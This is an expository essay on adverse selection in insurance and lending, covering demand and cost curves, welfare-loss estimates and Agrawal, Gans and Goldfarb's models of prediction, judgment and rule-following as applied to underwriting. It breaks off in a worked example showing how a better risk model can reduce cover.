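# Machine-learning prediction and adverse selection in insurance and credit markets

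## What adverse selection is and how economists measure its cost

Adverse selection occurs in insurance and credit markets when the customers most willing to buy at a given price tend to be the ones who cost the most to serve. It arises when customers know something about their own risk that the firm does not know or may not legally use. A health policy attracts people who expect to be ill, and an expensive loan attracts people who doubt that they will repay it. When an insurer raises its price to cover the extra cost, some of the safer customers leave and go without insurance that they would have bought at a price matching their own risk. Sometimes the whole market disappears. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s, but only since about 2000 have they made much progress in measuring the cost of adverse selection. Machine learning is relevant because the problem starts with what firms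 cannot predict about their customers.

### What an insurer sells

An insurance customer pays a price up front, and the insurer promises to pay some or all of the bill if a crash, a hospital stay or a burst pipe happens during the period of cover. The customer's expected cost is the average amount the insurer will pay in claims, excluding overheads. This is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability, so a customer with a one in ten chance of a $100 claim has an expected cost of $10.

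Most people would pay more than $10 to avoid that risk. Amy Finkelstein, an MIT economist, used these numbers in an interview with the podcast host Sean Carroll (Carroll, *Amy Finkelstein on Adverse Selection and Hidden Information*) and suggested that a person might well pay $11. The eleventh dollar is the risk premium, the amount a risk-averse person will pay above the expected cost. (Insurers also use "premium" to mean the price of a policy.) An insurer with many customers, whose losses do not all happen at once, pays out close to $10 per customer, so any price between $10 and $11 leaves both sides better off.

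Private information is what one side of a contract knows about the risk and the other side does not know or may not use. Finkelstein gives the example of her first car insurance policy. She got her licence at 17 in Manhattan and then never drove. When she bought a car in graduate school, she truthfully told the insurer that she had held a licence for ten years and had no accidents or speeding tickets. Her record was spotless, but she knew she was a bad driver. Although the insurer surely knew far more than she did about how often people crash in Massachusetts, it had to quote a price first. After that, she needed to know only whether she was a worse driver than the other people who got the same quote. This is why large insurers with a lot of data can still face customers who know something they don't.

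Adverse selection is easy to confuse with moral hazard, which is a change in behaviour, and so in cost, caused by being insured. When Oregon gave public health insurance to some people at random, they went to the doctor more than those who did not get it, although the two groups started out alike. Both problems make people with insurance look costlier than people without it, but adverse selection does so through who buys insurance.

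*Beyond Testing* (Einav, Finkelstein and Levin, 2009) defines adverse selection in a way that separates it from the effect of cover on behaviour. A contract is adversely selected if the people who choose it would cost more under it, on average, than everyone who was offered the choice would. Because both costs are calculated under the same contract, both include any effect of cover on behaviour, and the gap between them reflects differences between people.

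### How a market unravels

The classic argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer would value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at three quarters of *p* and will not pay *p* for it. This is true at every price, so no car is sold.

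In insurance, the buyer knows the risk better than the insurer does. Akerlof asked why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance when insurers could raise the price to match the risk. He answered that as the price rises, the people who still want the policy are those increasingly sure that they will need it, with the result that "no insurance sales may take place at any price". He cited a 1956 survey in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance and only 31 per cent of people over 65 did. Those figures fit the argument, but they would also fit a market in which insurers turned older applicants away.

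For example, an insurer might face four equally large groups of customers with expected yearly losses of 100, 200, 300 and 400. Each customer will pay up to 60 more than their own expected loss, so the groups will pay at most 160, 260, 360 and 460. Customers know which group they belong to, but the insurer does not, so it must charge everyone the same price. Competition keeps that price where the insurer just breaks even.

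1. With everybody in the pool, the average cost is 250, so the insurer charges 250. The safest group will pay no more than 160, and it leaves.
2. The three remaining groups cost 300 on average. At 250 the insurer loses 50 on every customer, so it raises the price to 300. The second group will pay no more than 260, and it leaves too.
3. The two remaining groups cost 350 on average, and the insurer charges 350. The third group will pay up to 360 and stays, as does the fourth. The price settles at 350.

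The insurer could not have kept the second group at any single price without losing money. It would have had to charge 260 or less, and the three groups it would then cover cost 300 on average. The only other break-even price is 400, with only the riskiest group insured. A rival could then offer 355, win the two riskiest groups and make a profit of 5 per person, so competition would soon push the price down.

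Covering the two safest groups would have cost 100 and 200 per person, and they valued the cover at 160 and 260. Leaving them uninsured therefore loses 60 per person, which adds up to half the total gain from insuring all four groups. The third group pays 350 for cover that costs 300, and the extra 50 subsidizes the fourth group, which pays the same price for cover that costs 400. This redistribution may be unfair, but it doesn't reduce the total gain.

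The result depends on the assumption that people would pay 60 above their expected loss. If they would pay 150 or more above it, everyone would stay at a price of 250 and the hidden differences would do no harm. At 120, only the safest group leaves. At 40, three groups leave and the riskiest buy alone at 400. The harm averaged over the whole population is 30 a head at 40, 60 and 120, because three quarters of people lose 40, half lose 60 or a quarter lose 120. The number of uninsured people is therefore a poor measure of the harm. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) makes this point in general terms.

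In the example, the riskiest group always keeps its insurance because it always values the cover at more than 400. For a market to disappear completely, the riskiest customers must be willing to pay hardly anything above the cost of insuring them. Einav and Finkelstein note that this can happen when those customers are certain to suffer the loss, because they then have no uncertainty to insure against.

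Something close to the full spiral took place at Harvard in the 1990s, after the university began contributing the same amount to every staff health plan, so that anyone who wanted a more generous plan paid the whole difference. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, found that adverse selection eliminated the most generous plan within three years. They estimated the loss at 2 to 4 per cent of Harvard's previous spending on insurance. The reform also pushed insurers to cut their prices, mostly by accepting lower profits, which saved 5 to 8 per cent, so on these estimates Harvard gained overall despite the spiral.

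### Demand, average cost and marginal cost

Akerlof's argument explains why a market might shrink but gives no way to measure the harm in a particular market. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010) supplied one in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*. They consider a choice between two contracts, most simply full cover and none, where only the price varies. Three curves then describe the market.

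The demand curve gives, for each price, the share of people who will buy. The average cost curve gives the expected cost of everyone who buys at that price, averaged over all of them. The marginal cost curve gives the expected cost of the people who are only just willing to pay that price, the ones whom a small price cut would bring in. In the four-group example the curves are steps:

| Share insured | Most the last group to join will pay (demand) | Expected cost of that group (marginal cost) | Expected cost of everyone insured (average cost) |
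|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 460 | 400 | 400 |
| 50% | 360 | 300 | 350 |
| 75% | 260 | 200 | 300 |
| 100% | 160 | 100 | 250 |

In most markets, demand and cost are largely unrelated. To use Finkelstein's comparison, a supermarket's profit on broccoli depends on how much it sells and at what price, not on who eats it. An insurer's costs depend on who its customers are, and the price it charges affects who buys. In the table, adverse selection appears as marginal cost falling from 400 to 100 as more people join. Average cost falls more slowly because it includes the higher-cost people who joined earlier.

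An insurer that charges everyone a single price breaks even when that price equals its customers' average cost. Competition keeps the price there, because a rival can undercut an insurer that charges more, and an insurer that charges less loses money. So the market covers people as long as demand is at or above average cost. In the table, this is true through the second row, where demand is 360 and average cost is 350, but not in the third, where demand is 260 and average cost is 300.

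Efficiency depends instead on comparing demand with marginal cost, because a person should have insurance if the cover is worth more to that person than it costs to insure them. In the table, demand exceeds marginal cost in every row, so everybody should have cover. The loss is the area between the demand and marginal cost curves over the people who should have insurance but do not buy it. Here the gap is 60 for half the market, so the loss is 30 per head of the population.

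In this simple setting, requiring everyone to buy at 250 eliminates the whole loss, but the safest group then pays 250 for cover it values at 160. A subsidy of 90 per person would lower the price to 160, and everyone would buy voluntarily. Cover would still cost 250 per person on average, so someone would have to fund the subsidy.

### Putting numbers on the loss

To estimate the curves, economists need prices that differ for reasons unrelated to the customers. They can use the same prices to estimate both demand, from how many people buy at each price, and cost, from what those buyers cost to insure. Marginal cost is the increase in total cost when one more customer buys. With one customer from each group, insuring the two riskiest costs 700 and insuring the three riskiest costs 900, so the third adds 200. Because everyone in the cost data holds the same contract, the slope of the cost curve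 also separates selection from moral hazard, which several older statistical tests could not do.

Einav and colleagues used price differences at Alcoa, an aluminium company, where employees doing similar jobs in different parts of the firm paid different prices for the same health plans. Employees who bought at higher prices cost more to insure, which showed that there was adverse selection. In a competitive market, it would cause a loss of just under $10 per employee per year, about 3 per cent of the total gain at stake. Monopoly pricing would have caused a loss roughly ten times as large. A subsidy large enough to remove the inefficiency would have cost society about five times as much as the benefit. Einav and colleagues stress that one firm's health plans do not support general conclusions.

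*Empirical Analyses of Selection and Welfare in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2023) collects the later applications, and the results vary widely. On Colorado's health insurance exchange, one researcher estimated that selection cost about $250 per person per year. In American flood insurance, prices rose by 91 per cent over six years while the average claims of the people who kept their cover rose by less than 4 per cent, which indicates hardly any selection. In rural Pakistan, researchers offered hospital insurance at four randomly assigned prices and found strong selection when individuals could buy for themselves. Most of that selection disappeared when a household had to insure all its members or none.

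The method also works for lending, with the interest rate in place of the price and expected default in place of claims. It needs some adjustment because a higher rate can itself cause people to default. An experiment with randomly assigned interest rates on a Chinese lending platform implied that adverse selection pushed rates to about 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if lenders and borrowers had the same information. The estimated welfare loss was modest, though, because borrowers' demand did not respond much to the rate.

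These estimates probably understate the harm. The curves take the contracts as given, so they miss the cost of policies that insurers never offer, or restrict with waiting periods and exclusions, for fear of attracting high-risk buyers. Einav and colleagues concede that this cost could be large in many settings. The method also treats what people will pay as the cover's true value to them, which is doubtful when buyers misjudge their own risk or, like many Canadians in a survey about long-term care insurance, barely know the product exists.

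The curves measure the value of insurance at the time of purchase, when people already know roughly how risky they are. Before learning whether they would be healthy or sick, people might also have wanted protection against becoming a bad risk. The demand curve leaves out the value of that protection, and including it can change the conclusion about welfare.

### When the safest customers buy the most

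In advantageous selection, the opposite case, the customers most willing to buy cost the least to cover. It can occur because people differ in caution as well as risk, and cautious people may both want more insurance and take more care. The usual example is long-term care insurance in the United States, where more cautious people take more precautions, are less likely to enter a nursing home, and are more likely to buy a policy.

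If the people willing to pay most for insurance have the lowest expected claims, marginal cost rises as more people join, average cost lies below it, and the risk is that too many people buy insurance. This can happen only if policies also cost something to administer. Suppose a cautious half of the market has expected claims of 100 and will pay 220, a careless half has expected claims of 200 and will pay 215, and each policy costs 30 to administer. The break-even price for the two groups together is 180, so both buy. But covering a careless customer costs 230 and is worth only 215 to that customer, so each such policy wastes 15. A tax on insurance could reduce this waste. Administrative costs also complicate the remedy for adverse selection, since requiring everyone to buy insurance may include people whose cover costs more than it is worth to them.

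### What the insurer prices and what it leaves out

The three curves describe a group of people whom the insurer charges the same price, and they reflect only the differences among those people that the price ignores. The curves are the same whether the insurer cannot see a difference or is not allowed to use it. In the 1990s, New York and New Jersey required insurers in the individual health market to charge everyone the same price, a rule known as community rating, and to accept every applicant. Insurers could see who was old and ill, but Finkelstein says in the interview with Carroll that the healthier customers left anyway and the market collapsed.

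How much of the difference in risk between customers is missing from the price depends partly on how well the insurer can predict claims, and machine learning is a tool for prediction. Athey's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* deliberately defines machine learning narrowly, as a field that develops algorithms for prediction, classification and grouping. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, illustrate prediction with face recognition. The algorithm receives many photographs, each labeled as containing a face or not, and estimates a function that predicts the label from the pixels. An insurance model can be built the same way, with facts from application forms in place of the pixels and past claims in place of the labels.

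*Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, 2026) describes how a motor insurer's model uses the driver's age, vehicle, region and claim history to estimate the expected number of claims over a period of cover. Multiplying this by the expected size of a claim gives the expected cost. That cost is an average for people with those characteristics, not a forecast of whether a particular driver will crash.

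The traditional formula adds up a separate effect for each fact (on a logarithmic scale), so it can understate risks that appear only in combination, such as an 18-year-old with a powerful car in a dense city, unless an actuary adds the combination by hand. More flexible methods can learn such combinations from the claims, given enough of them. Newer models can also use more kinds of data. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) reviews models that turn claim notes, photographs and sensor readings into numbers that a pricing formula can use, so that the condition of a roof, for example, can affect the price of insuring the house.

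The measured loss from adverse selection depends on which differences between customers insurers price. Einav and Finkelstein use gender as an example. Men and women form one market with one set of curves if the law forbids insurers to price on gender, and two markets, each with its own demand, marginal cost and average cost, if the law allows it. If customers knew nothing about their risk beyond their gender, marginal cost in each of the two markets would be flat and the loss from selection would be zero. More plausibly, they still know something more, and the combined loss in the two markets can then be smaller or larger than the loss in the single market, depending on who is pooled with whom. The Alcoa figure of just under $10 also depends on how the insurance was priced. It measures selection among employees whose price did not vary with their health, and a price based on a prediction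 of each employee's medical costs would have produced different curves and a different figure.

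## Prediction as an input to decisions: the account of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb

An estimate of a customer's expected cost is useful to an insurer only if the insurer acts on it, for example by setting a price or rejecting an applicant. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, base their general account of artificial intelligence on this link between prediction and action. In *Prediction Machines* (2018) and a series of papers, they treat machine learning as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction and work out which decisions change as a result. Most of their examples come from outside insurance, and their models leave out adverse selection. But the models give exact conditions under which a better prediction is worth acting on. With some changes, these conditions also apply to underwriting, which means sorting customers by predicted cost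 and charging each class its own price.

### Cheaper prediction and what it replaces

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define prediction as using information you have to produce information you don't have. The missing information can be about the present as well as the future. Judging whether a card payment that went through a minute ago was fraudulent is a prediction in this sense, and so is estimating a customer's expected cost.

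In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) compared machine learning with the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. Accounting, which had always needed arithmetic, became cheaper, and engineers rebuilt photography, which had relied on chemistry, around arithmetic. They expected prediction to spread in the same two ways. Firms that already forecast demand would do so at lower cost, and engineers would turn other problems into prediction. In driving, for example, programmers had tried to write a rule for every situation a vehicle might meet, which worked in warehouses but not on city streets. Developers later recorded millions of miles of human driving and trained a model to predict what a human driver would do.

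When something becomes cheaper, its substitutes lose value and its complements (the things people use with it) gain value. Human prediction is a substitute for machine prediction. In *The Economics of AI* (2024), a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, Agrawal gives the example of London taxi drivers, who studied for three years to learn the quickest routes through the city. A visitor with a navigation app can now do about as well. The complements of machine prediction include the data a model learns from, the actions that follow from a prediction, and judgment, which in this account means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation.

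The most basic complement to prediction is the decision itself. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) write in *Artificial Intelligence* that "Prediction has no value in the absence of a decision." They cite research on American judges, who must predict whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime if released before trial. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. A court cannot choose between these outcomes from the model's predictions alone, because the choice depends on how much harm a crime does compared with months in jail.

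### Judgment and the card payment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain judgment with the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank would approve a payment it knew was legitimate and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also has to know how costly each mistake would be.

Suppose a bank earns 2 by approving a legitimate payment, loses 100 by approving a fraudulent one, and loses nothing by refusing a fraudulent one. If a model estimates a 5 per cent chance of fraud, approving the payment loses 3.10 on average (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.10). If refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank 10 in lost goodwill, refusing the payment loses 9.50 on average, so the bank should approve it. If it costs only 1, refusing loses 0.95 on average, so the bank should refuse. With the same prediction, the right decision depends on the bank's estimate of the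 cost of lost goodwill.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, model a decision with two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action gives a known payoff *S* in either state. The risky action gives either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less, and the decision-maker does not know in advance which payoff it gives in each state. A prediction reveals the state. Judgment, which takes time, reveals the risky action's payoff in one particular state. In one of their examples, the safe action is a biopsy, which is costly but shows whether a patient has cancer, and the risky action is to leave the patient alone.

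An example shows how the two interact. Suppose *S* is 60, *R* is 100, *r* is 0 and the two states are equally likely. Before the decision-maker gives it any thought, the risky action has an even chance of paying 100 in each state, independently of what it pays in the other.

- With neither prediction nor judgment, the risky action is worth 50 on average, so the decision-maker takes the safe 60.
- With a perfect prediction and no judgment, the decision-maker knows the state but not what the risky action pays in it. It is still worth 50, and the payoff stays at 60.
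- With instant judgment and no prediction, the decision-maker takes the risky action only if it pays 100 in both states, which has a one in four chance. The average payoff is 70.
- With both, the decision-maker needs to know only what the risky action pays in the state that has occurred. The chance that it pays 100 there is one half, and the average payoff is 80.

Prediction is therefore worth nothing here without judgment, and judgment takes time in the model. If the chance of working out a payoff in each period is *a*, and money received one period later is worth a fraction *δ* of money now, then waiting for judgment shrinks the payoff to a fraction *a*/(1 − (1 − *a*)*δ*) of its full value. This fraction measures the quality of judgment. With *a* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.9, it is about 0.91. The table gives the average payoff at several levels of quality when the decision-maker makes the best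 use of whatever is available.

| Quality of judgment | Payoff without prediction | Payoff with prediction | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 60.8 | 72.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.95 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 11.4 |
| 1.00 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |

The value of the prediction rises with the quality of judgment until quality reaches about 0.94, and then falls. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements up to that point and substitutes beyond it. Above 0.94, a decision-maker without a prediction thinks quickly enough to make it worth considering both states in turn, so the prediction saves only the second round of thinking, and that saving shrinks as thinking gets faster. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general version of this result. They consider the complementary case more natural because real problems have many more than two states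 and nobody can think through all of them.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that better prediction lowers the value of spotting hidden advantages and raises the value of spotting hidden drawbacks. In its model, a risky action has either a hidden advantage or a hidden drawback, which a person may or may not notice. Without a good prediction, the firm takes the safe action, so only noticing an advantage can change its decision. With a good prediction, the firm often takes the risky action, and noticing a drawback can save it from a mistake. This reasoning extends easily to insurance, although the paper does not apply it there. If an insurer turns away unusual applicants by default, its most valuable underwriters are those who can recognize a good risk that looks bad. Once a model accepts most of the good risks by itself, the insurer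 has more need of people who notice problems the model missed, such as a damp wall.

### Do machines now have judgment?

Most of these papers date from before ChatGPT, and they describe the technology narrowly. In 2018 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote that no AI could work out a person's own sense of which outcomes are better. In 2019 they wrote that machine learning was an advance in one aspect of intelligence, prediction, and not a step towards general intelligence. By 2026 AI systems were doing a much wider range of work than forecasting demand or flagging fraud. They were writing long documents and working as agents, planning and carrying out long sequences of steps, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

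Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, a Harvard Business Review article, that tools which write and draw are still prediction engines and depend on people for relevant data and for judgment about when and how to use them. Agrawal explained in the podcast interview that a language model repeatedly predicts the next word, using a probability distribution learned from a very large amount of text. He had not expected such systems so soon, but denied that they changed the theory: "There has been zero advance in machines having judgment."

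This is right about how a language model produces text, but weaker as a claim about what will be left for people to do. A reader commenting under the 2016 article asked why a machine that can predict the human consensus on an ethical question could not adopt it. Another reader added that judgment is a complement to prediction when the machine predicts the state of the world, but a substitute when it predicts the human's action, as a self-driving car does. Developers have since done something close to this. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use it to steer the first. The result is still a prediction, but of human judgment, and an agent that chooses its own next step uses it where a person would once have had to choose.

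Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had partly allowed for this. In their 2016 article, they concede that some judgment tasks will become a series of predictions. According to erin-1919's *Power and Prediction book summary*, they say in their second book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), that a machine only appears to decide, because people have already written their judgment into it, and that statisticians can infer a person's judgment from past choices. If all of that still counts as human judgment, machines have none by definition, and we cannot use the claim to identify which jobs are safe.

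This dispute has little effect on insurance pricing. A customer's expected cost is a prediction under any definition, and a model that estimates it doesn't need general intelligence. The dispute matters more for decisions related to the price, such as how many good customers an insurer will risk offending to avoid a bad one. An agent might learn to imitate an underwriter's past choices about that, including the mistakes.

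### When to replace a rule with a decision

Firms without good predictions often do the same thing every time. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (2022, published in the *Journal of the Japanese and International Economies* in 2024), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this following a rule, and say that a firm makes a decision when its action varies with a prediction. The paper gives a simple condition for when a firm should switch from a rule to a decision, which is their most useful result for underwriting.

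There are again two states and two actions, but now the firm knows the payoffs. The action that suits the state pays *R*, and the other pays a smaller amount, *r*. The first state is more common and occurs with probability *p*. A firm that follows a rule always takes the action that suits the first state. It is right with probability *p*, so its average payoff is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

A prediction gives the firm a signal that is right with probability *e*, whichever state has occurred. Following the signal costs *λ*, because someone has to pay attention to it and work out what to do. The average payoff is then *eR* + (1 − *e*)*r* − *λ*. Subtracting one payoff from the other shows that the decision is at least as good as the rule when (*e* − *p*)(*R* − *r*) is at least *λ*, or

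*e* − *p* ≥ *λ*/(*R* − *r*).

The left side is how much more often the prediction is right than the rule, and the right side is the processing cost as a fraction of what is at stake.

If *p* is 0.8, *R* is 100, *r* is 0 and *λ* is 5, following the rule earns 80 on average, so the prediction must be right at least 85 per cent of the time to be worth using. In 100 cases, 80 are in the common state and 20 in the rare one. A signal with 85 per cent accuracy flags 17 of the rare cases and wrongly flags 12 of the common ones. Compared with following the rule, a firm that acts on all 29 flags gains 100 in each of the 17 cases and loses 100 in each of the 12. The net gain of 500 equals the processing cost of 5 for each of the 100 cases.

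Even with 85 per cent accuracy, 12 of the 29 warnings are false. A large share of false warnings is typical when the predicted event is uncommon, as serious insurance claims are. In the model, the signal is equally accurate in both states, but a real pricing model may be much better at identifying ordinary customers than dangerous ones.

A larger loss from a mistake can also raise the accuracy a prediction needs to be worth using. If the two states are equally likely, the other numbers stay the same and every wrong action pays 0, the prediction needs an accuracy of only 55 per cent. If one of the two possible mistakes pays −100 instead, a firm following a rule can always take the action that never leads to this mistake and still earn 50 on average. A firm that follows the signal will sometimes make the mistake, so it needs an accuracy of 70 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues use this result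 to explain why Amazon can leave product recommendations to a model, since a bad recommendation loses a sale at worst, while Facebook employs thousands of people alongside its model to check for harmful posts.

### The precautions a firm already has

A firm that follows a rule will sometimes be wrong, and it usually prepares for that. Agrawal and colleagues take two kinds of preparation from a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. Protection makes a bad outcome less likely, as when a builder uses brick instead of wood. Insurance reduces the loss from a bad outcome, as when a shop plans to sell off unsold stock at a discount. "Insurance" here usually means a firm's own precautions rather than a policy it buys, although one example is a payout after a fire. Ehrlich and Becker also used the term "self-insurance", which is better because it avoids confusion with the insurance industry.

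Precautions that a firm has already paid for make prediction less attractive. Protection raises the rule's chance of being right from *p* to *p* + *x*, and self-insurance raises the payoff from a wrong action from *r* to *r* + Δ. The condition for switching becomes

(*e* − *p* − *x*)(*R* − *r* − Δ) ≥ *λ*.

With the earlier numbers, an *x* of 0.05 and a Δ of 20, the rule earns 88 on average (0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 20). Following the signal earns 100 when it is right and 20 when it is wrong, minus 5. The signal now has to be right 91.25 per cent of the time to match the rule, because the rule is right more often than before and there is less to gain by being right.

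A new firm that has not yet paid for precautions can accept a less accurate prediction. If protection would cost it 3 and it has the same self-insurance, the rule is worth 85 to it, and it should use a prediction that is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A model with an accuracy of 90 per cent would therefore suit the new firm but not the established one. This is one reason a useful technology can spread slowly among large companies.

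Precautions can also hide the uncertainty they guard against. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of airports, which fill their terminals with shops and restaurants because passengers arrive early as a rule. Passengers who enjoy the wait are less likely to ask for a good prediction of how long the security queue will take.

The model implies that a firm that switches to prediction should stop spending on protection. The effect on self-insurance is less clear. The value of self-insurance is proportional to how often the firm is wrong, and a firm may switch to a prediction that is wrong more often than its old rule because switching saves the cost of protection. If processing cost 1 instead of 5, the new firm would switch at an accuracy of 82.5 per cent. It would then be wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent under the protected rule, and would have reason to buy more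 self-insurance.

Another advantage of rules is that other people can rely on them. Agrawal and colleagues add a second worker whose action should match the first worker's. Under the rule, the two always match. If the first worker instead follows a signal that is 85 per cent accurate and does not tell the second what it was, the second worker's best guess is right only 71 per cent of the time. The firm must then pay for better communication or accept the mismatches. Agrawal and colleagues call this the AI bullwhip effect. These results are theoretical, and the paper ends by suggesting how economists could test them with data from firms that adopt AI at different times.

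### Underwriting as a choice between a rule and a decision

Charging every customer the same price is a rule in this sense, while pricing each customer by predicted risk is a decision. This is an inference, since the 2022 paper does not discuss underwriting. The state is the kind of customer applying, and the action is the price. In the numerical example, *p* would be the share of applicants whom the standard price suits, *e* the accuracy with which the insurer sorts them, and *λ* the cost of sorting.

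Real insurers combine decisions with rules. A motor insurer that prices by age, vehicle and region already decides what to charge each class, but it follows a rule within the class, because everyone in it pays the same. A better model splits the class further, and the insurer must ask again whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra cost. Where the law requires community rating, the law imposes the rule. Predicting a customer's cost then has no value for setting the price, though it may still help the insurer choose where to advertise.

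Insurers' precautions also fit the model. A waiting period before cover begins makes it less likely that a new customer is already ill, so it works like protection. A cap on payouts limits the loss when the insurer has misjudged a customer, so it works like self-insurance. The model implies that good enough predictions would let insurers drop some of these restrictions, a benefit to customers that the usual measures of the harm from adverse selection leave out. It also implies that insurers who rely on such restrictions will be slower to invest in prediction.

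Insurance differs from these models because customers react to what the firm does. Most of the models have a single decision-maker. The one with a second worker gives both workers the same goal, and the firm's action never affects the state in any of them. In the four-group example, the price of 250 drove out the safest group, so the price changed the mix of customers it was supposed to suit. In the model's terms, *p* depends on the action. The consequences of a pricing mistake also depend on its direction, because overcharged customers can leave and undercharged customers have every reason to stay. The condition for switching measures only the firm's gain, which may differ from the gains or losses of customers and rival firms.

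Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's discussion of insurers is mostly about how they might reorganize. According to erin-1919's summary, *Power and Prediction* reduces home insurance to three decisions: whom to market to, what premium to charge, and which claims to pay. An insurer that could predict well at each step would be fast and cheap enough to beat its competitors on price and convenience. The same chapter suggests that an insurer able to predict particular dangers, such as an electrical fire, could pay for a device that reduces them.

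Whether a sensor is worth paying for depends on the house. If it costs 40 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a 50,000 fire from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, it saves 50 in expected claims, so the insurer should pay for it. In a safer house, where it lowers the chance from 0.1 to 0.07 per cent, it saves only 15. With a prediction for each house, the insurer can decide where to install sensors, and the houses that get them become cheaper to insure. This use of prediction lowers the total cost of claims, which pricing alone does not do. Goldfarb made a similar argument in a 2023 conversation published in UX Magazine's *AI Brings Cheap Prediction, Expensive Change* (2026), and added that such changes create winners and losers inside a company. At an insurer, the powerful people are the underwriters, whose job is to price risk.

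In the podcast interview, Agrawal argued that the laws against unfair discrimination by human underwriters in life, home and car insurance should apply equally to AI underwriters. He proposed that a public body test each system before use, as the American drug regulator tests medicines, and expected insurers to adopt AI much faster if the rules were clear. He didn't discuss adverse selection, although rules about which facts insurers may use also determine which facts known to customers are left out of the price.

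### What it costs to predict a loss

AI in general is getting cheaper to use, but in the Technology Policy Institute interview Agrawal accepted that every answer from a large generative model has a computing cost that is still too high for some uses. He blamed a sudden rise in demand for chips that manufacturers could not quickly meet. He expected the cost to fall a good deal as they built more capacity, until electricity was the main expense.

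An insurer's predictions may not become cheaper as quickly as a generative model's answers. A generative model can work out the answers to many of the questions people ask it, such as those on a science exam, from what it learned in training. But whether a particular house will burn down next year depends largely on chance and on facts about the house that may be unrecorded. Computing was never the main expense of insurance prediction, since a traditional pricing formula takes almost no computing power to run. Most of the cost is in collecting claims records and enough information about each applicant to use them, which can mean a medical examination or a visit to the property.

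Claims are also rare, so insurers learn from them slowly. To measure a claim rate of about 1 in 10 to within a tenth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, an insurer needs roughly 3,500 customers observed for a year. For a rate of about 1 in 100, it needs roughly 38,000. Machine-learning methods can reduce these numbers by using data from similar customers, but they still need enough claims to establish which customers are similar. An insurer that splits its customers into finer classes soon has too few claims in each class, however fast its computers are.

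Cheaper AI can still help with the data by turning the claim notes and photographs an insurer already has into usable information. The saving could be large, and it is greatest for insurers with long histories and many customers, because they have the most records to read. This agrees with the view of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb that data gains value as prediction gets cheaper.

Cheaper AI cannot fill some gaps in the data. An insurer observes the claims of people who bought its policies, but not of those who found the price too high and went elsewhere. If the safest customers left years ago, its records contain few people like them, and a model trained on those records will be least reliable for the customers the insurer would most like to win back.

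## What happens to a pool of customers when the insurer predicts risk better

Suppose an insurer works around these gaps in its records and can predict claims better. In the four-group example, people have expected losses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 and will pay up to 60 more than their expected loss. An insurer that cannot tell the groups apart charges 350 and covers only the two riskiest.

A new model then separates the two safer groups from the two riskier ones but does not distinguish the groups within each pair. The insurer breaks even at 150 on the safer pair and at 350 on the riskier pair. The safest group will pay up to 160, so it buys, as does everyone else. The riskiest customers pay what they paid before, because the safer groups had already left and were no longer subsidizing them.

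A perfect model would lead to prices of 100, 200, 300 and 400. Everybody would still buy, as they already did. The table shows what the cover is worth to a person in each group, minus the price.

| Expected loss | One price (350) | Two prices (150 and 350) | Four prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (no cover) | 10 | 60 |
| 200 | 0 (no cover) | 110 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 400 | 110 | 110 | 60 |
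| Total | 120 | 240 | 240 |

Going from one price to two doubles the total gain and leaves nobody worse off. Increasing the number to four only shifts 50 per person from the 200 group to the 100 group and from the 400 group to the 300 group.

Competition can still push insurers to take that last step. A rival able to recognize the safest group could offer it a price of 120, make 20 on each customer, and leave the first insurer charging 150 to people who cost 200. Each insurer therefore has a reason to pay for the finer model, though customers as a whole gain nothing from the expense.

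### When a better model reduces cover

Now suppose that people will pay up to 155 above their expected loss, so all four groups buy at 250. Insurers then adopt a new model that can identify the 200 group but can't tell the other three apart. Competition lowers the 200 group's price to 200. The other three groups cost about 267 on average, which is more than the 255 that the safest group will pay, so the safest group leaves and the price for the two riskiest groups rises to 350. The better prediction has left a quarter of the population without cover and raised the price for the two riskiest groups by 100.

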